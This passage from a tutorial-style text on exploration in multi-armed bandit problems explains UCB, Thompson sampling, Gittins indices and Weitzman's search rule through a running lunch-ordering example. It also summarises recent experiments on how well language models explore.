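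She can avoid this by lowering ε over time. With ε = (K log t/t)^(1/3) in round t, Slivkins obtains the same T^(2/3) rate as for explore-then-commit, and the agent doesn't have to know the horizon. This ε falls slowly, so the newcomer would still order at random 52% of the time around her 100th lunch and 27% of the time around her 1,000th.

Like explore-then-commit, epsilon-greedy ignores what the agent has learned when it explores. About 17 of the 23 comes from salads she orders long after she knows she doesn't want them.

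### Successive elimination

1. Start with every option active.
2. Try each active option once.
3. For each one, calculate the range from its average minus r to its average plus r, where r = σ√(2 · ln T/n) and n is its number of trials.
4. Drop any option whose whole range lies below that of another, and return to step 2.

With this rule, the newcomer stops trying salad well before soup, and she doesn't need to know the gaps. Over 1,000 lunches, if her averages come out close to the true values, she drops salad after 56 plates and soup after 346 when noise is high, for a regret of 56 × 0.5 + 346 × 0.2 ≈ 97. When noise is low, she drops salad after 3 plates and soup after 14, for a regret of 4.3.

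The high-noise figure is about three times the regret of explore-then-commit with a well-chosen n, because this rule is set without knowing the gap and requires near certainty before dropping an option. Its advantage appears over long horizons. For fixed utilities, its regret is of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the worse options, and it is never more than order √(KT log T). Slivkins proves both bounds, using a wider r than the one here, from the fact that an option can't remain for many trials unless it is nearly as good as the best.

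*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a version that works in stages. The agent tries every option m times, drops the clearly poor ones, tries the rest another 4m times, and so on. This is convenient when feedback arrives in batches, such as a monthly survey.

### Upper confidence bounds

1. Try each option once.
2. Before each later trial, give every option a score equal to its average plus a bonus of σ√(2 · ln t/n), where t is the total number of trials so far and n is the number for that option.
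3. Choose the option with the highest score.

An option can have a high score because it has done well or because the agent has hardly tried it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the standard bound that determines the size of the bonus. The average of n ratings falls short of the true utility by more than u with probability at most exp(−n · u²/(2σ²)). When u equals the bonus, this probability is at most 1/t.

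Suppose the newcomer has had 32 lunches, so that each bonus is too small about 3% of the time at most.

| Dish | Plates | Average | Score, high noise | Score, low noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 20 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Soup | 8 | 0.65 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Salad | 4 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

With high noise she orders soup, because eight unreliable ratings leave it quite possible that soup is better than curry. If her averages stay the same, she has soup seven times in a row and then goes back to curry. With low noise she stays with curry.

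The same bonus leads her to try curry again after one overcooked plate. With only curry and soup on the menu and high noise, one curry rated 0.2 and four soups averaging 0.6 give curry a score of 1.10 and soup a score of 1.05, so she orders curry at her sixth lunch.

UCB has regret bounds of the same order as successive elimination, but it usually needs fewer trials. Under successive elimination, she orders soup and curry equally often until each range has shrunk to half the gap on either side. Under UCB, she orders curry so often that its bonus becomes small, and she stops ordering soup once its bonus is about equal to the gap. This takes about a quarter as many plates of soup, or 86 over 1,000 lunches with high noise, which matches the number in the Lai–Robbins bound.

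The rule's main drawback is that it requires a value for σ. It also makes the same choice every time until new feedback arrives, so if the newcomer used it to order a week's lunches in advance, she would order soup seven times.

### Thompson sampling

1. For each option, keep a bell curve that describes the agent's beliefs about its utility. If the agent starts with no opinion, the curve is centred on the average feedback and has standard deviation σ/√n.
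2. Draw one random value from each curve.
3. Choose the option with the highest value, then update its curve.

This rule dates from 1933 and was originally meant for medical trials. It chooses each option with the probability that the agent currently assigns to that option being the best. With the 32 lunches in the table and high noise, the newcomer would order curry 56% of the time, soup 39% and salad 5%. With low noise, she would order curry 88% of the time and soup 12%.

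For bell-curve noise, Thompson sampling also attains the Lai–Robbins bound over long horizons. It works better than UCB when feedback is delayed, because it makes a fresh draw for each choice, so a week's advance orders would include several dishes. It can also use earlier experience to set its starting curves, but if those curves are too narrow and in the wrong place, it behaves much like greedy choice.

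*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) compared four of these rules over 500 rounds, with 1,000 runs per rule. Payoffs were 0 or 1, and the results imply that the best option paid off about 60% of the time and the others about 40%.

| Rule | Regret | Rounds on the best option | Runs that never chose it in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 82% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 74% | 0% |
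| Epsilon-greedy | 45.0 | 55% | 23% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 52% | 47% |

Nearly half the greedy runs had abandoned the best option by the halfway point. The 23% for epsilon-greedy suggests that ε was very small or shrank quickly, because with a steady 10% of random choices among a handful of options, almost every run would have returned to the best option by chance. An agent with fixed utilities and a fair idea of σ should normally use UCB or Thompson sampling. Which of the two it uses matters less than using either one instead of greedy choice.

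### When the noise is unknown or unequal

The newcomer may not know how noisy her ratings are, and underestimating σ is more dangerous than overestimating it. With soup averaging 0.6 and a single curry rating of 0.2, UCB would take about 3,900 lunches to send her back to the curry if she assumed σ was 0.1 when it was really 0.5. Overestimating σ only makes her explore more than necessary, but this can waste many lunches because the number of trials grows with the square of the assumed σ.

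One safe choice is to set σ to 0.5, the largest standard deviation that ratings between 0 and 1 can have. UCB1, the original version of UCB, is even more cautious, with a bonus of √(2 · ln t/n), twice the bonus for σ = 0.5. After the 32 lunches in the earlier table, its scores are 1.29 for curry, 1.58 for soup and 1.62 for salad, so she would have to order the salad.

She can also estimate σ from repeated trials. She adds up the squared differences between each rating and the average for that dish, divides by the number of ratings minus the number of dishes, and takes the square root. With 32 ratings of three dishes, the estimate is typically within about 13% of the true value. With four ratings of one dish, the typical error is about 40%, and two similar ratings in a row can make the noise seem close to zero. It is therefore better to start with a cautious guess for σ and to combine ratings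 from all the dishes if their noise is similar.

*Bernstein's inequality* gives a bonus that takes advantage of low variance without relying on a bell curve. In the form that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* states, the bonus for an error probability of δ is

v · √(2 · ln(1/δ)/n) + B · ln(1/δ)/(3n),

where v is the standard deviation of the ratings and B is the furthest a rating can be from its mean. With v = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 1/32, the scores are 0.82 for curry, 0.89 for soup and 0.72 for salad. She would try the soup, whereas with bell-curve noise of the same size she stayed with curry. The second term protects her against rare but extreme ratings that she may not have met yet. It shrinks faster than the first, and after 100 trials it is less than half as large. If she has to estimate v as well, she needs a somewhat larger bonus.

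If the noise differs between outcomes, the bonus should use a separate σ for each. To compare two outcomes with as few trials as possible, the agent should try them in proportion to their standard deviations. Suppose the curry comes from a different cook each day and has σ = 0.5, and the soup comes from a tin and has σ = 0.1. The newcomer can rank them with a 5% chance of error after 21 curries and 4 soups. If she tried them equally often, she would need 18 of each and would lose 3.6 on soup instead of 0.8.

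### Low regret or the best outcome by a deadline

If the newcomer is sampling the menu to choose a dish for a wedding, only the final choice matters. This problem is called *best-arm identification*. The agent tries either to minimize the chance of error in a fixed number of trials, or to use as few trials as possible while keeping that chance within a fixed limit.

A rule that keeps regret low gathers little evidence about the options that look worse, so it is not ideal for this purpose. Suppose there are only two dishes, curry and soup, and she has 100 lunches before the wedding, with high noise. UCB would typically have her eat about 83 curries and 17 soups, for a regret of 3.4. With that split, she would choose the wrong dish about 7% of the time. If she ate each dish 50 times, her regret would be 10, but she would choose the wrong dish only 2.3% of the time.

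With more than two options, she should stop trying the worst ones early. If she splits 90 lunches evenly among all three dishes, she picks the wrong dish about 6% of the time. If she instead tries each dish 10 times, drops the one with the lowest average, and tries each of the other two 30 more times, she picks the wrong dish at most 5% of the time.

Low regret gives some guarantee about the final choice. If a diner's rule has regret R(T) after T lunches, she can pick one of those lunches at random and recommend its dish, which will fall short of the best dish by exactly R(T)/T in expectation. Slivkins notes that agents who care only about the recommendation can do much better over long horizons. If they just alternate between the options, the chance of error shrinks almost exponentially with the number of trials.

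### Which lottery teaches most

In the lottery version, the newcomer can't always try the dish she wants to learn about, so she has to consider which dishes each order might bring. Suppose she has ordered a3 fifty times and a1 five times, and has had 40 curries, 10 salads and 5 soups. Her averages happen to be right, so a3 looks best at 0.70 and a4 is second at 0.65.

As before, the variance of the estimated difference between a3 and a4 is σ² · Σ d(o)²/n(o), where d(o) is the difference between the two orders' probabilities of bringing dish o. Soup accounts for 91% of it. One more plate of dish o lowers the variance by σ² · d(o)²/(n(o) · (n(o) + 1)). Averaging this over the dishes that an order might bring shows how much the order is likely to teach her:

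expected reduction for order a = σ² · Σ P(o|a) · d(o)²/(n(o) · (n(o) + 1)), summed over all outcomes o.

| Order | Expected fall in variance | Regret per order | Fall per 0.01 of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 15.1% | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| a2 | 0.2% | 0.15 | 0.01% |
| a3 | 0.2% | 0 | – |
| a4 | 11.4% | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| a5 | 3.2% | 0.24 | 0.1% |
| a6 | 0.3% | 0.40 | 0.01% |

If she has to choose an order for the wedding by a deadline, a1 is the best test, because it always brings soup. If she cares about every lunch, a4 is better, because she loses half as much by ordering it, even though it brings soup only three times in four. She learns almost nothing about this comparison from order a3, however many times she has it. Information-directed sampling is based on the same trade-off between regret and information.

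If she has only the ratings (linear feedback), she can use LinUCB, which extends the UCB bonus to this case. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, use it to help language-model agents decide which other agent to consult. Let x be the list of probabilities for an order, written as a column. The rule keeps a matrix A, which starts as a small number λ times the identity matrix and gains x · xᵀ each time the agent places an order. The bonus for an order is

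α · √(xᵀ · A⁻¹ · x),

where α sets how much the agent explores. The bonus is small if a combination of past orders already predicts the value of the new one. For example, a2 is a mixture of a3 and a6, so after 30 ratings each of a2 and a6 with high noise, the newcomer can predict the value of a3 with a standard error of about 0.17 without ever having ordered it. Order a1 still has the largest possible bonus, α/√λ, because nothing she has ordered contains soup.

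To settle one particular comparison, she can choose the order that most reduces the variance of that difference. If the list d holds the differences in probability between the two orders, a rating of order x lowers the variance by

σ² · (dᵀ · A⁻¹ · x)²/(1 + xᵀ · A⁻¹ · x).

This formula assumes that all orders have equally noisy ratings. But the random draw of outcomes makes some lotteries noisier than others, so she may learn less from an order that looks informative than the formula predicts.

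### Do language models explore enough?

Language models increasingly act as agents that must learn by trial and error, usually with no exploration rule except what they infer from the text in their context. Several recent experiments have tested them on bandit problems.

Choi and colleagues asked a model to pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each agent and how well that agent had done. They ran each of three models (GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B) 30 times, for 50 rounds per run. UCB mostly favoured the better agent while still trying the other. The models tended to settle on one agent within a few rounds and use it almost every time, and in many runs it was the worse one.

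This setting is a hard test because even after 25 questions to each agent, the worse one would look better about 24% of the time. Choosing the worse agent in every round would also yield only 5 fewer correct answers, so committing early is not such a bad policy when there is so little time to learn. But Qwen2.5-7B often committed early to the worse agent even when one agent was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, a mistake that a few more trials would have corrected. GPT-5 explored more than the other two, though less consistently than UCB.

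A second test, with Qwen-7B and success rates of 60% and 40%, helps explain the problem. In 50% of runs without help, the model mostly used the worse agent in the last ten rounds. This fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to choose. The calculator also halved regret, bringing it almost level with UCB itself. The model could follow the rule but couldn't reliably do the arithmetic, so the practical remedy is to have ordinary software calculate the scores.

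Making a model's output more random is a poorer remedy. Gurjar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on the same 500-round problem as the rules in the earlier table, with 20 runs per setting. At the usual randomness settings, in 85–90% of runs the model never chose the best option during the second half. A much higher setting eliminated this failure and reduced regret from about 90 to 35, still twice that of UCB.

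The names of the options can also mislead a model. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and varied only the options' names. Regret ran from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. The main comparison had no noise, so one trial of each option was enough to find the best. UCB1 scored 0.15, the score an agent would get over ten rounds by trying each option once and then staying with the best.

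With meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B had regret between 0.15 and 0.16. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. OLMo-3.1-32B did even worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB1 in most conditions, but its regret was 0.56 in a clothing task where the names suggested the wrong item. Each condition had only ten runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The models were using the names as evidence about the rewards. This helps when the names are accurate, and Qwen3-32B did better than UCB1 with helpful names. Warning in the prompt that names might be misleading usually, but not reliably, reduced regret when they were.

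Models do better when they reason at length before answering, mostly because they interpret evidence better. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*) gave people and models a best-arm problem with a deadline. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player had between 2 and 15 presses to find it. Some buttons were unavailable in some rounds. The best possible strategy succeeded in 67.8% of games, and people and the best models succeeded in about 61%. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Every model lost more than people did from poor button choices.

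The problem also appears in more realistic tasks. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose batches of experiments from seven laboratory datasets, such as measurements of protein variants. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, yet mostly proposed experiments close to ones they had already seen, where there was little left to learn. When the researchers removed the earlier results from the prompt, the models explored more widely. This suggests that they were trying to explore but were too strongly influenced by the examples in the prompt. Giving them a statistical model's uncertainty estimates only partly corrected this, perhaps because the language model still made the final choice from thousands of candidates, whereas in the calculator test it chose from a list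 of two scores.

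## Deciding whether another trial is worth its cost

An agent can use a rule such as UCB to decide when to explore without calculating how much it expects to gain from the next trial. An agent that starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing its beliefs about its own utilities, can calculate that gain and compare it with the trial's cost. This turns Cyert and DeGroot's idea of investing in information into an explicit calculation.

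Suppose the best outcome the agent knows is worth k, and it expects an untried outcome to be worth less than k. If m rounds remain after the trial, then

value of the trial = m · E[max(û − k, 0)] − (k − expected utility of the untried outcome),

where û is what the agent will expect the new outcome to be worth once it has tried it. The agent gains only if the trial changes its later choices. If no possible rating could do that, the trial is worth nothing as information.

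### An untried dish

Suppose the newcomer knows soup is worth 0.6 and has never eaten curry. She thinks curry is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and she would learn its exact value by eating one plate.

She expects 0.5 from the curry, 0.1 less than from soup, so she expects to lose 0.1 by trying it. There is a 40% chance that the curry is worth more than 0.6, in which case it is better than soup by 0.2 on average. The trial therefore gains her an average of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for each later meal. One later meal isn't enough to make up for the loss, but two are, so she should try the curry if she has three or more meals left, counting the trial itself.

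With n meals left and soup worth k, the trial pays if (n − 1) · (1 − k)²/2 is more than k − 0.5. This simplifies to

k < √n/(1 + √n).

The limit is 0.63 for three meals, 0.76 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. Someone staying for a hundred meals should try the curry even if she already has a dish worth 0.9.

She should also try it straight away, because she loses another 0.08 with each lunch she waits. Houlding shows more generally that information can't become more valuable by arriving later in a sequence of decisions, because fewer choices are left for it to improve.

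### What noise does to the value

With noisy feedback, the newcomer may switch to a curry she doesn't really prefer or reject one she would have liked. She also has to discount a good rating, since part of it is probably luck. In the table, soup is worth 0.6 and she chooses permanently between the two dishes after one plate of curry.

| Feedback | Rating needed to switch | Chance of switching | Gain per later meal | Meals left for the trial to pay |
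|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.60 | 40% | 0.080 | 3 |
| Low noise (σ = 0.1) | 0.60 | 40% | 0.075 | 3 |
| High noise (σ = 0.5) | 0.85 | 27% | 0.022 | 6 |

In practice, the trial is worth slightly more than this, because she keeps rating the curry after she switches and can return to soup if the curry disappoints her.

Houlding gives a similar example in which someone chooses three times between an apple, worth 1, and a banana, worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise. If eating one banana reveals what bananas are worth, the information is worth 0.3. If the experience is misleading 30% of the time, the information is worth only about 0.1. The first banana's expected value is 0.1 lower than the apple's, so in the noisy case it is barely worth trying.

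However, judging noisy trials one at a time can be misleading. Suppose soup is worth 0.8 and noise is high. A single curry would almost never change the newcomer's mind, so it gains her only 0.00016 per later meal. She loses 0.3 by trying it and would need about 1,900 later meals to recover that. Trying 25 curries loses her 7.5 but gains her 0.015 per later meal, so she recovers the loss in about 490 meals. If she has 1,000 lunches ahead of her, trying all 25 is therefore worthwhile, even though trying only one would not be.

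### Weitzman's rule for costly search

Sometimes the agent does all its testing before it settles on one outcome. Say the newcomer is choosing a dish for a wedding, and the cook offers her small tastes. Each taste tells her exactly how good the dish is, but it takes time and trouble, which we count as a loss of 0.02. She has to decide which dishes to taste, in what order, and when to stop.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, called this Pandora's problem, with a closed box for each option. His solution gives each box a *reservation value* z, which solves

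c = E[max(v − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box and v is the unknown reward inside. If the agent already had something worth z, it would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. The rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value, and to stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation values of all the closed boxes.

For a dish that is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, the equation is (1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, so z = 0.8. The newcomer should keep tasting such dishes until she finds one worth at least 0.8. If there are plenty of them, this takes five tastes on average, at an average total cost of 0.10. The dish she settles on is worth 0.90 on average, so she is left with an average of 0.80 after subtracting the cost of tasting, which equals the reservation value.

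When two options have the same average reward, the more uncertain one has a higher reservation value. A dish equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 has a reservation value of 0.96, while one equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 0.6 has a reservation value of 0.56. If she has soup worth 0.6 to fall back on, she should taste the risky dish and skip the safe one. It doesn't matter how bad a dish might be, because she doesn't have to serve it.

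An example by Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, shows why she can't just taste the dish with the greatest expected immediate improvement. The agent already has a reward of 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one, box 1 would be better, with an expected improvement of 1 after costs, compared with 0.6 for box 2. But the reservation values are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so Weitzman's rule is to open box 2 first. This yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1. An agent that starts with box 1 and finds 14 will stop, even if box 2 contains 18. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

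The rule is optimal if rewards are independent, opening a box fully reveals its reward, and the agent must open a box before taking its reward, can return to any opened box, and keeps only one reward. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that if the agent may take a box unopened, both the best order and the best time to stop can change. Deadlines are a more serious problem. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) constructs a case with two boxes in which a tiny difference in reservation value makes the rule open the wrong one first, and it can then do arbitrarily worse than the best possible. There is no comparably simple rule for correlated rewards, which would arise if one cook made all the curries, and *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) notes that researchers know little about the general case.

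Weitzman warned that his rule can fail if the agent collects rewards while still searching. The newcomer usually does this, because she eats every lunch she tries.

### The Gittins index for repeated choice

When the agent enjoys or suffers the result of every trial and discounts the future by a factor β per round, it can use the *Gittins index*. Suppose the newcomer can choose only between an uncertain dish and a familiar dish worth λ. The index of the uncertain dish is the value of λ at which she would be indifferent between ordering it at least once more and eating the familiar dish for good. A dish whose utility she knows has an index equal to that utility. Each day she orders the dish with the highest index.

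For an untried dish with exact feedback and utility uniform from 0 to 1, the index solves

(1 − β) · (λ − 0.5) = β · (1 − λ)²/2.

The solution is √n/(1 + √n) with n = 1/(1 − β), the same formula as for n meals without discounting. With β = 0.99, the index is 0.91. So if there are several such dishes, she tries a new one each day until she finds one worth more than 0.91.

With noisy feedback, the index accounts for every later trial of the dish as well as the next one, so it avoids the mistake of judging each trial on its own. Like a UCB score, it is higher than the agent's estimate, and the gap shrinks as evidence accumulates.

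Surprisingly, the agent can score each dish without looking at the others. The mathematician Richard Weber explained why this works.

1. Suppose the restaurant charges for each plate in units of utility. It sets the price of each dish at its index, which is the price at which the newcomer could just break even by ordering the dish for as long as it suited her. If the index later falls below the price, the restaurant lowers the price to match, but it never raises a price.
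2. At these prices, no way of ordering gives her an expected profit. Her expected enjoyment therefore can't exceed what she expects to pay.
3. The price of a dish depends only on her past ratings of that dish, and it never rises. Because early payments count for more, she would pay the greatest discounted total by always ordering the most expensive dish.
4. If she follows the Gittins rule, she orders in exactly this way. She also breaks even, because she never leaves a dish while its index is above its price. Her enjoyment then equals the largest total that any way of ordering could make her pay, so no other rule can give her more.

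The third step fails if a rating of one dish changes her opinion of another, or if a dish changes while she isn't ordering it. The theorem also assumes that she chooses one option per round, and that she either discounts by a constant factor or faces a process that is certain to end through her own choices. In the lottery version, getting salad when she orders a3 changes her estimate of a6, so the Gittins rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. A fixed departure date also removes this guarantee, because every untried dish becomes less worth trying as the date approaches, whether she orders it or not.

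Scully and Terenin call the theorem fragile but recommend the index as a design principle even where it isn't optimal. They report that it performs strongly when the values of different options are correlated. But the index can be hard to compute, especially when beliefs can vary continuously, as they do with bell-curve noise. For most agents, UCB or Thompson sampling is easier to use.

### Stopping with the wrong favourite

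An agent that follows the optimal rule may settle on the wrong outcome and never find out, even when feedback has no noise. Suppose β = 0.99 and the first dish the newcomer tries is worth 0.92. Each untried dish has an 8% chance of being better, but its index is only 0.91, so she never tries one. This is the right decision given her beliefs, because a trial would lower her expected value by 0.42 at the next lunch and raise it by only 0.0032 at each later lunch, a total discounted gain of 0.32.

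With noise, she may also give up on a dish she has tried many times. Suppose a familiar dish pleases her half the time, and a new one is equally likely to please her 70% or 30% of the time. A pleasing lunch is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. She should keep ordering the new dish until it has disappointed her j more times than it has pleased her, then return to the familiar dish for good. If the new dish is the 70% one, the chance that she ever gives it up is (3/7)^j. The best j depends on how much she values future lunches.

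| Discount factor | Best j | Chance of abandoning the good dish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

As with greedy choice, she then gets no new ratings that could change her mind. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. Michael Rothschild described it in 1974 for a shop that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* recounts that he treated the problem as a two-armed bandit. A shop that experiments optimally may still charge the wrong price forever. Easley and Kiefer studied a more general problem in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) and found that the agent's beliefs always settle, but not necessarily on the truth. In some cases, complete learning is optimal.

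Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, proved that an optimal discounting agent with independent options tries all but one of them only a finite number of times. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, reached the same conclusion without assuming independence, provided that no two options are equally good. They measure experimentation by how much expected utility the agent gives up in each round compared with its current favourite. Under an optimal rule, the expected total is at most

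β/(1 − β) · (E[utility of the best option] − E[utility of the worst option]).

The agent can always stop experimenting and keep its current favourite, so it gives up utility now only if it expects to gain enough later to make up for it. It can never expect to do better than if it knew all its utilities, so the total it is willing to give up is limited, and it must eventually stop experimenting. If it kept returning to two options forever, it would learn the value of both, and would then give up a fixed amount each time it chose the worse one.

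Such an agent might seem irrational to an observer. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, considers the reverse problem, in which a walker knows how bad a snake bite would be but not how often there is a snake in the grass. The optimal walker stops crossing the grass only after meeting a snake, and from then on always takes the long way round. This looks like an overreaction to one vivid event, followed by stubborn habit. Likewise, the newcomer in the table gives up right after a disappointing plate and never goes back.

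Incomplete learning is compatible with the theory of bandit rules whose average regret falls to zero, because the two results use different criteria. Average regret gives every lunch equal weight, whereas discounting with β = 0.99 gives a lunch 500 days from now less than 1% of the weight of today's. A loss of 0.2 at every lunch forever is then as bad as losing 20 today. The newcomer in the table accepts a small risk of this loss to avoid more disappointing lunches now. Over a very long stay, her average regret settles at ½ × 0.034 × 0.2, or about 0.003 per lunch, instead of falling to zero. UCB would eventually bring it to zero by sending her back to the dish occasionally, but most of the benefit would come too late to matter to her. As β approaches 1, the two criteria become more alike, and her chance of abandoning the good dish falls to zero.

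The appropriate criterion depends on why the agent discounts. De Lara interprets the discount factor as the chance of surviving to the next round, so β = 0.95 corresponds to 19 further rounds on average. A newcomer who might be transferred to another town at any time has good reason to stop exploring early, unlike one who is certain to stay and cares as much about next year's lunches as today's.

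### Trial aversion

Some people avoid unfamiliar things even when they might like them. Houlding calls this *trial aversion*, by analogy with risk aversion, in his thesis and in a later paper with Coolen, *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (2011). Trial aversion concerns uncertainty about how much one will like an outcome that is certain to occur, whereas risk aversion concerns uncertainty about which outcome will occur.

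Let θ be a number describing the agent's unknown tastes, and let u(o|θ) be the utility of outcome o if θ is correct. The agent is trial averse towards o if

u(o|E[θ]) > E[u(o|θ)].

This means that it would rather have o with average tastes for certain than with tastes that might turn out better or worse. Houlding's example is a person for whom an apple is worth 1 and θ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal chances. At θ = 2 a banana is worth exactly as much as an apple. The expected utility of the banana depends on how utility varies with θ:

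| Utility of a banana | Expected utility | Attitude to the trial |
|---|---|---|
| θ − 1 | 1.0 | neutral |
| e^θ − e² + 1 | 3.7 | seeking |
| ln(θ/2) + 1 | 0.9 | averse |

A trial-averse person who has only one choice to make takes the apple. But she should try the banana if she has at least one later choice and a single taste would show her which fruit she prefers. She gives up about 0.10 by trying it, but has a one in three chance of finding the banana better than the apple by 0.41, an expected gain of about 0.14.

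Unlike risk aversion over money, trial aversion as defined here often depends on an arbitrary scale, because tastes often have no natural one. In the last row of the table, the banana is worth 0.31, 1 or 1.41 to a person whose taste is numbered 1, 2 or 3. If we number her tastes by those values instead, she becomes trial neutral, though nothing about her has changed. The concept is therefore informative only when θ measures something with its own units, such as how much sweetness a person likes. Whichever scale we use, the expected utility already includes the effect of trial aversion, so an agent that subtracted a further penalty for unfamiliarity would count that effect twice.

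Houlding suggests that trial aversion could explain loyalty to familiar brands. He also notes that people often order meals they have never tasted. He speculates that trial aversion increases with age, but he doesn't test this.

### What experimenting reveals about a person

An observer may be able to infer from someone's choices whether she is unsure of her tastes. In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) gives the example of Alice, who knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber. She takes the bus today if she is going to walk to work from tomorrow, but takes Uber today if she will be choosing between the two again. She is willing to try Uber for the information when she can use it later, which makes her preference between the two rides appear to reverse.

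Cooke defines a person as experimenting with b instead of a if she chooses a whenever her next choice is already fixed, but chooses b when she will be free to choose between them again. The definition doesn't require the observer to know her beliefs or utilities.

The underlying model has two periods. The person chooses something to consume now and a menu to choose from later, and she values the pair at

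expected utility now + weight × expected utility of her best choice from the menu, given what she has learned.

The weight can be more than 1 if the later period stands for many meals. Cooke derives this formula from axioms about choices. One group of them makes her ranking of fixed future meals independent of what she consumes today, which rules out habits and a taste for variety. The others concern what she can learn:

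- In the simplest version, consuming one thing teaches her nothing about any other. Her beliefs about different goods are then independent, as the Gittins index also requires.
- In another version, trying Lyft may tell her something about Uber. Consuming a good still teaches her only through the utility she gets from it, and there is no better way to learn about a good than to consume it.
- If goods can teach her about each other in this way, Cooke also requires one option that teaches her at least as much as any other, such as a sampler plate with a little of everything. The simplest version rules out such an option, so the two versions are separate cases of the model and neither includes the other.

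These axioms exclude learning by introspection. If Alice could discover her taste for Uber by thinking about it on the bus, she would want to keep her options open even after an uninformative ride.

Cooke proves that, under the axioms, a person who experiments with b instead of a must think either could be better. The converse doesn't hold, because she may be unsure and still decide that the trial isn't worth making. But an observer who can vary the alternative can always detect uncertainty. Suppose the newcomer chooses between curry, whose utility she believes is uniform from 0 to 1, and a familiar dish worth k, and will choose again tomorrow with a weight of 1. She experiments with the curry if k is between 0.5 and 0.586. If she were certain of her taste for curry, she wouldn't experiment with it for any k. The observer also learns the utility she expects from the curry, which equals the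 lower end of the range.

In Cooke's model, a person learns the exact utility of whatever she consumes. If feedback were noisy, the reversal would still occur, but over a narrower range of k that might be hard to find.

Cooke suggests looking for experimentation in antidepressant prescriptions, because the drugs affect patients differently. If a doctor gives one drug to a patient who will return regularly and another to a patient with the same symptoms who probably won't, the doctor may be experimenting on the first patient. This is weaker evidence than the theorem requires, since regular visits also make it safer to prescribe a drug that needs monitoring. To rule out that explanation, the observer would need a regular patient whose next prescription was already fixed.

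## Learning from comparisons and costly answers

In Cooke's model, an observer works out a person's tastes by watching what she chooses. Some agents can learn only this way, because they never feel a reward or receive a rating. Suppose the newcomer now knows what she likes and has an app that orders lunch for her. The app has the menu and a record of which dish arrived, but no measure of how much she enjoyed it, so it has to ask her which of two options she prefers.

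### Noisy choices

People make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The *Bradley–Terry model* captures this with one formula. The probability that a person chooses outcome i over outcome j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (u(i) − u(j)))).

The *rationality parameter* β (unrelated to the discount factor in the previous section) measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she answers at random, and as β grows she picks the better option more often. At β = 5, the newcomer chooses curry over soup 73% of the time, soup over salad 82% and curry over salad 92%.

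The app can run the formula backwards. If she chooses i over j with frequency p, then

u(i) − u(j) = (1/β) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

The logarithms for her three comparisons are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5. Dividing by 5 gives the true differences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the model is right, the first two logarithms must add up to the third, as they do here, so the app can check the model by asking all three questions.

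Her choices don't determine the zero point or scale of her utilities. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every utility while halving β. Neither change affects which lunch order is best, but the ambiguity matters if the app has to weigh her enjoyment against something with its own units, such as the nuisance of another question.

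### Why the order is not enough

As β grows without limit, the newcomer's chance of choosing curry over soup approaches 100%, and so does her chance of choosing curry over salad. In the limit, her answers show how she ranks the dishes but not how far apart their utilities are. As before, that is enough for ordering dishes by name but not for choosing between orders such as a1 (certain soup) and a2 (curry or salad with equal chances). Order a1 is better only if the utility of soup is above 0.55, the halfway point between salad and curry. So a1 is better when soup is worth 0.6, but a2 would be better if soup were worth 0.5.

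At β = 5, her mistakes show that soup is closer in value to curry than to salad, because she picks soup over salad more reliably than she picks curry over soup. The app can draw this conclusion without an estimate of β, but it needs about 130 answers to each of the two questions to reduce the risk of error to 5%.

### How much the noise helps

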